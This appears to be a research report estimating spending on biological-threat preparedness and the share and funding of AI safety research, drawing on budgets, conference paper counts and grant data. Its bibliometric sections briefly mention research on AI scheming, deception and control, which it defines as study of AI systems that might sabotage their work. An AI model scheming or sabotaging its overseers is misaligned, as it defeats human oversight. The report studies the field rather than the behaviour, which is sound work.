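Estimates of American spending on biological threats in 2019 vary even more, from $3.2 billion to the $17 billion that 80,000 Hours now cites, depending on the definition. The Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* describes an analysis that defined health security broadly and covered nearly 200 programs in 12 departments. More than half of the money was for programs that prepare for several kinds of emergency at once. Gregory Lewis's *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, written for 80,000 Hours early in the COVID-19 pandemic, starts from a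 health security total of $14 billion that probably comes from this series. It then counts only the $1.6 billion for biosecurity and the $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness, which gives the $3.2 billion estimate.

Both figures are valid, but they can't be combined into a trend because they use different definitions. Lewis acknowledges that some of the multi-hazard money he left out is probably relevant to biological risks. A hospital that can handle a surge of burn victims, for example, is also better prepared for a surge of flu patients. On the broader definition, spending rose by 59 percent between 2019 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Comparing Lewis's figure for 2019 with the broader one for 2026 would make it look as if spending had risen more than eightfold.

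### From $130 billion to $1 billion

80,000 Hours cites an April 2024 estimate that worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks was around $130 billion. This is a rough extrapolation, not a sum of budgets. It assumes, based on American and British data, that a little over 1 percent of the world's health spending of about $10 trillion went to biosecurity.

The author also originally mistook a Biden administration funding request for annual American spending, which he put at about $88 billion. The Office of Management and Budget describes the request as $88.2 billion in mandatory funding, available over five years, on top of the ordinary biodefense budget. After a reader pointed this out, the author corrected the American figure to $24.3 billion and kept the worldwide total, but added that his $100 billion for governments was effectively an upper bound and that the true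 figure could be half that or less. The $130 billion is therefore better treated as a ceiling for a loosely defined category that includes vaccine development, disease surveillance and much ordinary work on infection.

Lewis, at the other extreme, estimates that the world spends the equivalent of about $1 billion a year on reducing global catastrophic biological risks, meaning risks of events that would kill roughly 10 percent or more of humanity. The figure is "quality-adjusted", so he counted spending at less than its full value if it did little to prevent a catastrophe of that size.

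Lewis suggests picturing each existing program as an arrow whose length is its budget and whose direction shows how closely its work matches the goal of preventing catastrophe. In simpler terms, the adjustment is a weighted sum:

$$\text{adjusted spending} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Here $s$ is what a program spends and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how useful that spending is against the worst outbreaks. An anthrax vaccine would get a weight near zero, while a drug that worked against many families of virus would get a high one. If $1 billion went to the vaccine at a weight of 0.05 and $200 million to the drug at a weight of 0.8, the adjusted total would be $50 million plus $160 million, or $210 million. (These weights are invented for the example.)

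Lewis calls his $1 billion result a guesstimate. Readers can check it only roughly, by calculating the average weight it implies. His American base of $3.2 billion would need an average weight of 0.31 to give $1 billion, and a lower one once other countries' spending was included. That weight seems reasonable, but so would one half or twice as large, and nobody could tell which is right by looking at budgets.

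The figure also doesn't fit well with 80,000 Hours' usual practice of counting only direct effort under neglectedness. 80,000 Hours says most of the $1 billion funds work that isn't explicitly aimed at catastrophic risks but is unusually useful for reducing them. An analyst who counts the $1 billion under neglectedness and also raises tractability because ordinary public health helps would be counting the same work twice.

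Direct effort is much smaller. The April 2024 estimate also included charitable foundations, which spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity in the loose sense. Only about 4 percent of that, or roughly $40 million, went to priorities specific to catastrophic risk. This $1 billion is similar to Lewis's figure only by coincidence, since it is unadjusted spending by foundations alone, while Lewis's is an adjusted figure for everyone.

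| Source | Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by 80,000 Hours | 2024 | Disease outbreaks, worldwide | up to $130 billion |
| Broad tally cited by 80,000 Hours | 2026 | US biodefense | $27 billion |
| Broad tally cited by 80,000 Hours | 2019 | US biodefense | $17 billion |
| Office of Management and Budget | FY2022 | US biodefense, unclassified, without COVID-19 emergency money | $12.1 billion |
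| Lewis, for 80,000 Hours | 2019 | US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $3.2 billion |
| Lewis, for 80,000 Hours | about 2020 | Catastrophic biological risk, quality-adjusted | about $1 billion |

### How much of the money is research

Most of these totals combine research with stockpiles, surveillance, training and hospital preparations. The official American count doesn't separate research from the other spending. The Office of Management and Budget divided the 2023 request of $11.3 billion by purpose. The largest category, at $5.9 billion, was preparedness, which can include both developing vaccines and storing them. Response had $1.2 billion, surveillance and detection $0.6 billion, and prevention less than $0.3 billion. Another $2.9 billion, a quarter of the total, was uncategorized.

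A better guide is the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds most American research on infection. According to an opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026), which cites a news report in *Nature*, NIAID's budget is $6.6 billion and about a third of it funds projects on biodefense and emerging infectious diseases. That comes to about $2.2 billion, or 8 percent of the broad $27 billion figure for 2026.

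This is a minimum, because other agencies also pay for research. The most important is the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which works with companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. BARDA is part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) describes ASPR as leading the development, purchase and stockpiling of these products, and its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026) shows a total budget of $3.7 billion. Adding all of that to the NIAID share would give $5.9 billion, about 22 percent of the broad figure. This total greatly overstates ASPR's research, because its budget also pays for stockpiles and emergency response, but it leaves out defense and agricultural research. A reasonable guess is that research makes up between a tenth and a quarter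 of American biodefense spending on the broad definition, and a larger share on the official one.

Most of this research is about natural diseases. For example, CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that, for avian flu, NIH would support vaccine trials and studies of new treatments, ASPR would maintain the capacity to manufacture vaccines, and the CDC would watch for emerging viruses. This work would also help against an engineered flu virus, but no budget shows how much anyone spends on research specifically about engineered pathogens.

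Funding for infectious disease in general is larger and even less specific. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the CDC's core public health budget for fiscal year 2026 at $9.2 billion. That budget covers much more than infectious disease, and most of it is not for research.

### Money that follows events

American biodefense grew out of the anthrax letters and the September 11 attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush’s FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* summarizes an analysis by Alan Pearson, who found that the government spent $5 billion to $7 billion a year from fiscal year 2002 onward. Project BioShield, a fund for buying medical countermeasures, added $3.3 billion in 2004 and 2005, with another $2.2 billion planned for 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense,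 Fiscal Years 2001-2009* (2008) puts the total since 2001 at nearly $50 billion. New funding went mainly to researching, developing and buying countermeasures.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that only 2 percent of more than $36 billion in federal biodefense funding, or roughly $700 million, was for preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. The prevention category in the official request for 2023 also came to about 2 percent, although it covered different activities.

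Lewis describes funding for health security as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after a disaster and lose interest when another doesn't follow. The paper count fits this description well, but the budget fits it less well, at least in the 2000s, because regular biodefense spending stayed at its new level for years after the attacks. The emergency COVID-19 supplements of 2020 and 2021, by contrast, were one-time appropriations, so the Office of Management and Budget left them out of its baseline.

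American agencies think the regular budget is too small. In July 2026, ASPR (2026) published a joint estimate that medical countermeasures would need $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025–2029, or about $13.4 billion a year. Funding at the level proposed for 2026 would cover half of that. The agencies made the estimate without regard to competing priorities, so it reflects what they would like to do more than what a government weighing other needs would choose. They also have to plan for known threats and new natural pathogens, so the shortfall isn't only in research on engineered pandemics.

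### The Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty that bans biological weapons has very little money. When Lewis wrote, the Biological Weapons Convention had 183 member countries but only around three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant, which suggests a few million dollars a year at most. These figures date from around 2020 and may have changed since. The members' 2017 meeting took place only because some countries had paid more than they owed, and the 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of funds.

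The Convention's budget pays for meetings and administration, not research. The treaty's main weakness is that it has no way to verify whether countries comply, and more money alone wouldn't fix that. Members have agreed to share information about their laboratories and defense programs, but according to 80,000 Hours, fewer than half had done so in the three years before Lewis wrote.

### Changes in American policy, 2025–2026

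As with climate research, the second Trump administration asked for much deeper cuts than Congress was willing to make. It requested $27.9 billion for NIH in fiscal year 2026, a 39 percent cut, according to COSSA (2025), an association that lobbies for the social sciences. Pandora Report (2025), a biodefense newsletter, describes proposals to close the CDC's Global Health Center and end American funding for Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries.

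Congress left the main budgets for 2026 nearly intact. The CDC's core budget fell by only 0.2 percent, and ASPR's rose slightly. Duke's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* puts the administration's 2027 request for NIH at $41 billion, 13 percent below the 2026 level. That implies a 2026 budget of about $47 billion, compared with about $46 billion the year before. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* also proposes a cut, of $355 million, which would leave ASPR with $3.3 billion.

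Agency totals can hide large changes, however. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, reported that the administration had begun to cut or eliminate many biodefense programs early in 2025. That August, the health department began to wind down 22 BARDA projects, worth about $500 million, on mRNA vaccines. Some of the first COVID-19 vaccines were of this type. Developers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new pathogen quickly, so these projects were probably more relevant to an engineered pandemic than their share of the budget suggests.

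The administration has also changed the vocabulary at NIH. According to Infection Control Today, *Nature* reported that managers told staff to remove the word "biodefense" from the agency's website. The Infection Control Today author thinks NIAID's money for this work is in jeopardy. If researchers respond by describing the same projects in other terms, counts based on the word "biodefense" will fall further than the research does. In climate change research, labeling has probably had the opposite effect, adding papers to the count.

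In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. The order also suspended such funding in the United States until the government had a new policy, and told officials to revise or replace the oversight rules issued a year earlier. But the 2026 federal budget includes money to develop a "Biothreat Radar" system for detecting new pathogens, according to 80,000 Hours.

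The order shows a problem with counting all pathogen research as work against the risk. An experiment that makes a virus more contagious might help scientists recognize a dangerous mutation in nature, or it might lead to a pandemic by causing an accident or supplying a method. A narrow count would probably include the resulting paper either way. If the suspension stops some of these experiments, the count will fall even though the world could be safer.

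### Work that stays out of print

Some research on biological threats never reaches a database because its authors or their employers keep it private. One reason is information hazard, the risk that publishing true information will help someone do harm. This matters more for deliberate threats than for natural ones, because an attacker can learn from a paper about a vaccine's weaknesses.

Lewis warns that dangerous information includes general principles that would make an attacker more effective, as well as specific instructions. Many past attempts to use disease as a weapon failed through incompetence, and he does not want to make future attackers more competent. A researcher who takes this advice might show an analysis of the worst scenarios to a few colleagues or officials and never submit it to a journal. A narrow count is therefore likely to miss some of the work most directly concerned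 with catastrophe.

It's less clear that laboratory scientists hold back many results. They usually decide for themselves whether an experiment is too risky, and they gain jobs and reputations by publishing. If several groups could make the same discovery, only one needs to be optimistic about the danger for it to be released. Lewis calls this the unilateralist's curse. Journals are a weak barrier because an author rejected by one can try another. When researchers who had synthesized horsepox, a relative of smallpox, approached *Science*, the editor declined partly because of the "significant administrative burden" of handling such a paper. 80,000 Hours complains that scientists still lack strong norms against sharing dangerous findings, which suggests that caution keeps relatively few laboratory papers from being published.

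Researchers who find a new danger sometimes decide that a public warning is worth the risk. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a technical report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Such bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working toward creating them, but the group concluded that nobody should do so unless research shows it to be safe. Nobody can make these organisms yet, so a warning could still influence what scientists choose to build.

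Governments also classify some of their work. Military laboratories still publish, and the Army's infectious disease institute has almost as many papers in Mulakoli and colleagues' collection as the CDC. But the official biodefense budget excludes classified programs, and outsiders would find it hard to estimate their size.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret program called Biopreparat that, at its height, spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people. Historians and defectors allege that its scientists engineered pathogens to be more lethal and to resist treatment. It may have been the largest research effort on engineered pathogens in history, yet a search of the scientific literature from those years would reveal almost nothing about its purpose. Counting it as research on the risk would be misleading, however, because its scientists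 were creating the danger that biodefense researchers try to prevent.

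## The share of AI research that is about safety

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. In the narrow sense, it covers misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), misuse, and loss of control of highly capable systems. Wider definitions also include more ordinary failures, such as an image classifier misreading a blurred photograph. At leading AI conferences, safety in the narrow sense grew from less than 1 percent of papers in 2020 to about 6 percent in 2025. A far larger count, using a wider definition, implies that safety makes up roughly 3 percent of all AI research.

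### Counts of conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most influential work at annual conferences, the best known of which are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In a 2026 count, a language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers these three had accepted since 2019 into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class, limited to frontier systems and misalignment, contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent.

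*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, adding a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. Its definition of safety is also narrow: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A cheap model first screened every abstract, keeping borderline papers, and passed on 3,172 as possible safety papers. Another model then rated how central safety was to each one and dropped those where it was only a side note, which left 2,182. The screening alone would have given a count 45 percent higher.

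| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% | 34 of 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% | 160 of 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% | 580 of 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% | – | – |

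The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's papers. Both counts use nearly the same four classes, and both relied on models from DeepSeek. An error in the definitions or the models would probably affect both counts in the same way.

A better check is to repeat the work with an unrelated model, which Silva and Oduro did on a sample. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the screening stage. They agreed less often, 85 percent of the time, on whether safety (or ethics, which the study also tracked) was central enough for a paper to stay in. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

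$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the models agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46, which is only moderate and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 72 percent of the time. One of them then read the 34 papers on which the models had disagreed at this stage and sided with the original model on 29. The total for any one year could therefore be off by a fair amount, but errors of this size can't explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

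The number of safety papers at the ten conferences grew 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, partly because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers overall. Safety's share of accepted papers grew about 13-fold.

### A much wider count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks AI safety research across the whole English-language literature. It lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019–2024 with at least one author at an American organization, or 21 percent of the world's AI safety articles. That implies a worldwide total of about 56,000. The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12 percent, imply the same total.

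ETO describes its definition of AI safety research as "broad by design". It covers any research focused on making AI systems do their jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions", including work on noisy data, bias, testing, explaining a system's outputs, and systems that cooperate with people. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

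In some respects, though, ETO's definition is narrower than those used for the conferences. It usually excludes research agendas and work on public policy. It also excludes work on indirect effects of AI, such as the possibility that widespread use might eventually destabilize some kinds of government. Some of the writing most directly concerned with catastrophe would therefore not count as safety research.

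According to ETO's *Documentation*, the classifier's underlying collection has over 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects, including preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review). Staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand. When two specialists independently labeled the same article using a written definition of safety research, they agreed only 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword matches, to label a larger set of articles roughly, and trained the classifier on the results.

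In tests, 73.1 percent of the articles that the classifier marked as safety research really were (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the safety articles in the test set (its recall). These errors push the count in opposite directions, and anyone can correct for both:

$$\text{true number} \approx \text{number marked} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = 56{,}000 \times \frac{0.731}{0.798} \approx 51{,}000$$

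The true number is probably lower still. Some of the test articles came from conferences and workshops ETO had chosen for their relevance to safety. Safety articles are rarer in the AI literature as a whole, so a larger share of the articles the classifier labels as safety research there will be false positives.

An older estimate from the same project, that safety makes up only 2 percent of AI research, still circulates. It comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which counted about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* publicized it, along with a figure of 5 percent for American authors. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeated the 2 percent estimate for 2018–2023 and counted about 45,000 safety articles.

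The current share seems to be closer to 3 percent. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research from 2019–2024. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so the 56,000 on safety are 2.8 percent of the total.

ETO has revised its data, so the change from 2 to 3 percent is not a reliable measure of growth. Its earlier figures imply about 13,500 American safety articles for 2018–2023, compared with 11,829 for 2019–2024. Moving the period forward by a year should have raised the number, since American output was growing. The drop is probably due to ETO's more accurate data on where authors work.

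### Why the totals differ so much

For 2019–2024, the three conferences published 585 safety papers in the narrow sense, and ETO's total is almost 100 times as large. Most of that difference comes from how many papers each count started with:

$$\frac{56{,}000}{585} \approx \frac{2{,}000{,}000 \text{ AI papers}}{31{,}566 \text{ AI papers}} \times \frac{2.8\%}{1.85\%} \approx 63 \times 1.5$$

ETO's collection of AI papers is about 63 times as large as the three conferences' output, while its share of safety papers is only 1.5 times as high. The definition of safety research matters more than these ratios suggest, because ETO's collection includes many applications of AI in fields such as medicine, and probably very few of those papers would meet a narrow definition. Under ETO's definition, the share at the three conferences would probably be well above 2.8 percent.

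Comparing similar conferences shows the effect of the definition more directly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers they kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, or 2.8 percent of the papers searched. Silva and Oduro put the share at 3.1 percent over the same years.

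The two shares are close, but they are based on largely different papers. Silva and Oduro compared the collections paper by paper and found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data. Their screening had classified only 27 percent of these as safety, 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. The reliability papers were classified differently because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and related topics as safety. Some of the general machine learning papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense.

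### What conference counts leave out

The three main conferences reject 70 to 80 percent of submissions, and the counts described above mostly exclude workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Much AI safety research appears only in those forms.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way to include preprints. Its author started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude pick out and summarize the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about safety. This is more than in either conference count, though the method favors topics that were well represented in the original 350.

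Counting only conference papers underrepresents newer topics the most. Research on control, for example, is about how people could get useful work from an AI system that might be trying to sabotage it. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a 2025 review of the field, lists 22 papers on control. The count of three conferences includes 9 from eight years, and Silva and Oduro found 2 from six years.

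Companies also don't publish some of their safety work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI development safe from large-scale accidents and misuse. It gives several reasons why a company might not publish such work. Techniques that make a model safer can also make it more useful, so publishing them may help competitors. Details of a defense may help people get around it, and sometimes researchers don't want to spend the time writing a paper.

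Even published company research can be missing from the standard databases. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly work, and had to collect them from the company's website. Of the 9,439 generative AI papers they counted from five companies and six American universities, they classed 1,178, or one in eight, under safety and reliability. This share is high, but the definition is broad, and these institutions do an unusually large amount of safety research.

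It's hard to tell whether companies are becoming more secretive. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that companies increasingly keep findings internal. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* relays complaints from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that permission to publish is hard to get, but these are anecdotes from people the author knows. It also finds that safety's share of Anthropic's publications has fallen, and suggests this could be because other parts of the company now publish more. In that case, the amount of safety research may not have fallen.

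### Who writes the papers

Most of the growth in safety papers at conferences has come from outside the organizations that specialize in AI safety. The count of three conferences included a check of each safety paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, as well as the leading AI companies. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did, or 16 percent. Papers without such a link therefore increased by 800, compared with 145 for papers with one.

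The check misses some links, for example when authors thank a mentor in an appendix. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Including those would raise the 2026 figure to roughly 167 papers, but more than four fifths of the papers would still have no link. The percentage for 2019 means little because it is based on nine papers.

Counts of people give a similar impression. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety organizations had the equivalent of 620 full-time technical researchers in 2025. Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition and found 9,634 people who had written papers with safety keywords and no ethics keywords since 2020. Most of them must be students, professors and engineers who have other interests besides safety.

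In both conference counts, the share of safety papers jumped between 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots came into wide use, which suggests that chatbots are one reason for researchers' interest in safety. Silva and Oduro note that work on attacking, training and restricting language models grew as companies released them. A researcher who had studied how to fool image classifiers could now study how to fool chatbots, and the paper would count as safety research under both narrow definitions.

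Labeling may also contribute, as it probably does for climate change, because the classifiers read only titles and abstracts.

In ETO's data, American output of safety research, broadly defined, rose by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output by 365 percent and Indian output by 1,481 percent. China's share of this research is 12 percent in the data, but the true share is probably higher because the collection leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

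### What the papers are about

Both conference counts sorted the safety papers by topic, using almost the same list:

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting hostile inputs) | 298 | 127 |
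| Red-teaming (provoking bad behavior to find weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards, such as filters | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work people can't easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
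| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 113 | 151 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability is the largest topic in both counts. The figures for adversarial robustness and red-teaming differ greatly between the counts, but together the two topics make up 25 percent of the papers in each. Both topics are about attacks on models, and the classifiers evidently separated them differently.

The counts also differ for the early years. Silva and Oduro classified 56 percent of the 2020 papers as interpretability and closely related work, and that share fell to 33 percent by 2025. In the count of three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The two counts include only 26 and 34 safety papers from 2020, so a few classification decisions could produce this difference, and the early percentages are not very reliable.

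Some topics have shrunk as a share of the field without losing papers. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. There were 6 papers on it in 2020 and about 8 in 2025.

Companies seem to have similar priorities. Delaney and colleagues found that 39 percent of the three companies' papers were about improving the use of human feedback in training and 24 percent were about interpretability. None were mainly about control. Human feedback also makes chatbots more pleasant to use, so companies have a commercial reason to study it.

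### What should count as safety research

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against defining AI safety by existential risk. They think this definition excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The most common type was noise and outliers in data, and the least common was undesirable behavior, which includes whether a system would accept correction. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, such as work on aircraft and medicines.

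Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh show that a lot of research fits a broad definition of AI safety, but their search almost guaranteed this result. They looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that cope with noise and outliers. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Their search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth. But their argument about who gets excluded doesn't depend on the numbers, and a review can't settle which definition people should use.

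Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow definition because AI companies use it in their safety policies, and then criticized it for what it omits. Only 11 percent of the papers they classed as safety mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of those they classed as ethics. None of the safety papers names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that under their rules most work on social bias counts as ethics, so part of this contrast follows from the definition. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. Some critics say that the focus on safety draws attention away from present harms.

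The division also appears in coauthorship. Roytburg and Miller report that 83 percent of coauthor links join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. That probably overstates the separation, because the calculation appears to leave out authors whose papers match both sets of keywords, and they make up 51 percent of the people in the network. The paper's separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) fit the overall figure exactly if it excludes those authors.

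### How many of the papers concern catastrophe

Few conference papers deal directly with the scenarios that worry scholars of catastrophe. Silva and Oduro count 28 papers across four topics (control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk), or 1.3 percent of the safety papers in their count. The same topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3 percent, in the count of three conferences. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field has published hardly any research on the dangers cited to justify it.

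A paper can help prevent a catastrophe without being about one. Researchers who worry about loss of control often study interpretability because they hope to detect a model's harmful plans before it acts on them. Others study scalable oversight because people will need a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

But not all of the 2,182 papers are about catastrophe. An interpretability paper may explain how a small model does arithmetic, and a red-teaming paper may be about getting a chatbot to swear. Silva and Oduro found that 37 percent of the safety abstracts described no harm, either to society or from the model's own behavior. Most of these papers would presumably not count by the strict standard that CSER's screeners apply to climate papers.

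The count of papers at three conferences does not score each paper for relevance to existential risk. Such a score was considered but dropped because language models judged relevance poorly and even people sometimes disagreed. The number of conference papers that bear on catastrophe is therefore somewhere between a few dozen and about two thousand, depending mainly on how much credit one gives to interpretability and to training methods that companies would have developed anyway.

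## Money for AI safety research

Philanthropists gave roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025 and may commit about three times as much in 2026. In 2014 the whole field spent less than $2 million. These sums cover safety in the narrow sense, but include training programs and some policy work as well as research. Comparable figures for governments and AI companies don't seem to exist, so nobody knows the total.

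### Estimates up to 2023

The earliest figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, did almost all of the work and together spent $1.75 million. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had programs on AI safety. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, which the author called "a very loose guess". A later overview of the field's funding cites the same article for a 2017 figure of about $9 million, perhaps from a different version.

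The author added up the budgets of organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI. For organizations that did so only part of the time, the author estimated the relevant share of their budgets from their lists of projects. The total excludes computer scientists who worked for other reasons on related problems, such as how to verify that software does what it should.

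The estimate tries to count money in the year researchers spend it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a large round of grants in 2015, and the author assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Counting the grants when they were awarded would have put the whole amount in 2015 and shown a sudden jump followed by a fall.

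The estimate for companies is a rough number of researchers multiplied by $300,000 each, including overheads and computing. Several researchers had recently moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism notes that such a move could raise a person's cost in the estimate about tenfold without changing what they produced. Some of the growth in 2016 therefore probably came from higher pay.

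Two estimates from around 2020 are much higher but cover somewhat different things. 80,000 Hours calculated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million.

The later overview is more detailed and relies mainly on funders' grant databases. Its figures for around 2023 are:

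| Source of money | Amount | How the author estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | Grant database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Published grants |
| AI companies' safety teams | $32 million | Staff numbers multiplied by cost per person |
| Universities and the US National Science Foundation | $11 million | One federal program plus a guess |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | Two thirds of all its grants |
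| Individual donors | at least $2 million | Guess |

The rows add up to about $125 million, or closer to $120 million if money that appears twice is counted only once. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year, and the fund then granted that money to others.

### What a grant total leaves out

Grant databases usually record a grant's full amount in the year it is awarded. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave a research center in Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years, so the data overstate what researchers could spend in 2021 and understate what they could spend in the next four years.

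Some recorded grants may never have been paid. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the overview's author warns that the figure could be too high if many of the grants went unpaid.

Very large gifts are also difficult to count. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, more than five times the field's estimated spending in 2023. The overview leaves this gift out, which seems right for a measure of research, since an organization can hold such a gift for many years or spend it on other causes.

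The biggest uncertainty is how much universities contribute. The overview's estimates range from $220,000 a year, counting only academics connected with effective altruism, to $64 million if other academics are included. The author settled on about $1 million, excluding the federal program. Another writer on the same forum argues that academia contributes about as much as effective altruist donors do, even after heavily discounting work that is only loosely relevant.

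An estimate of $1 million is almost certainly too low now. In the count of three conferences, about 800 safety papers from 2026 had no visible link to the field's usual organizations and funders. At $50,000 each in salaries and computing, an invented but modest figure, those papers would have cost $40 million.

### Philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly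 more than in all of 2025.

Even for this one funder, the total depends on the definition. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The rest of the $351 million, more than half of it, went to security and field-building. A mid-2026 digest of funders puts the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds at about $400 million for 2025.

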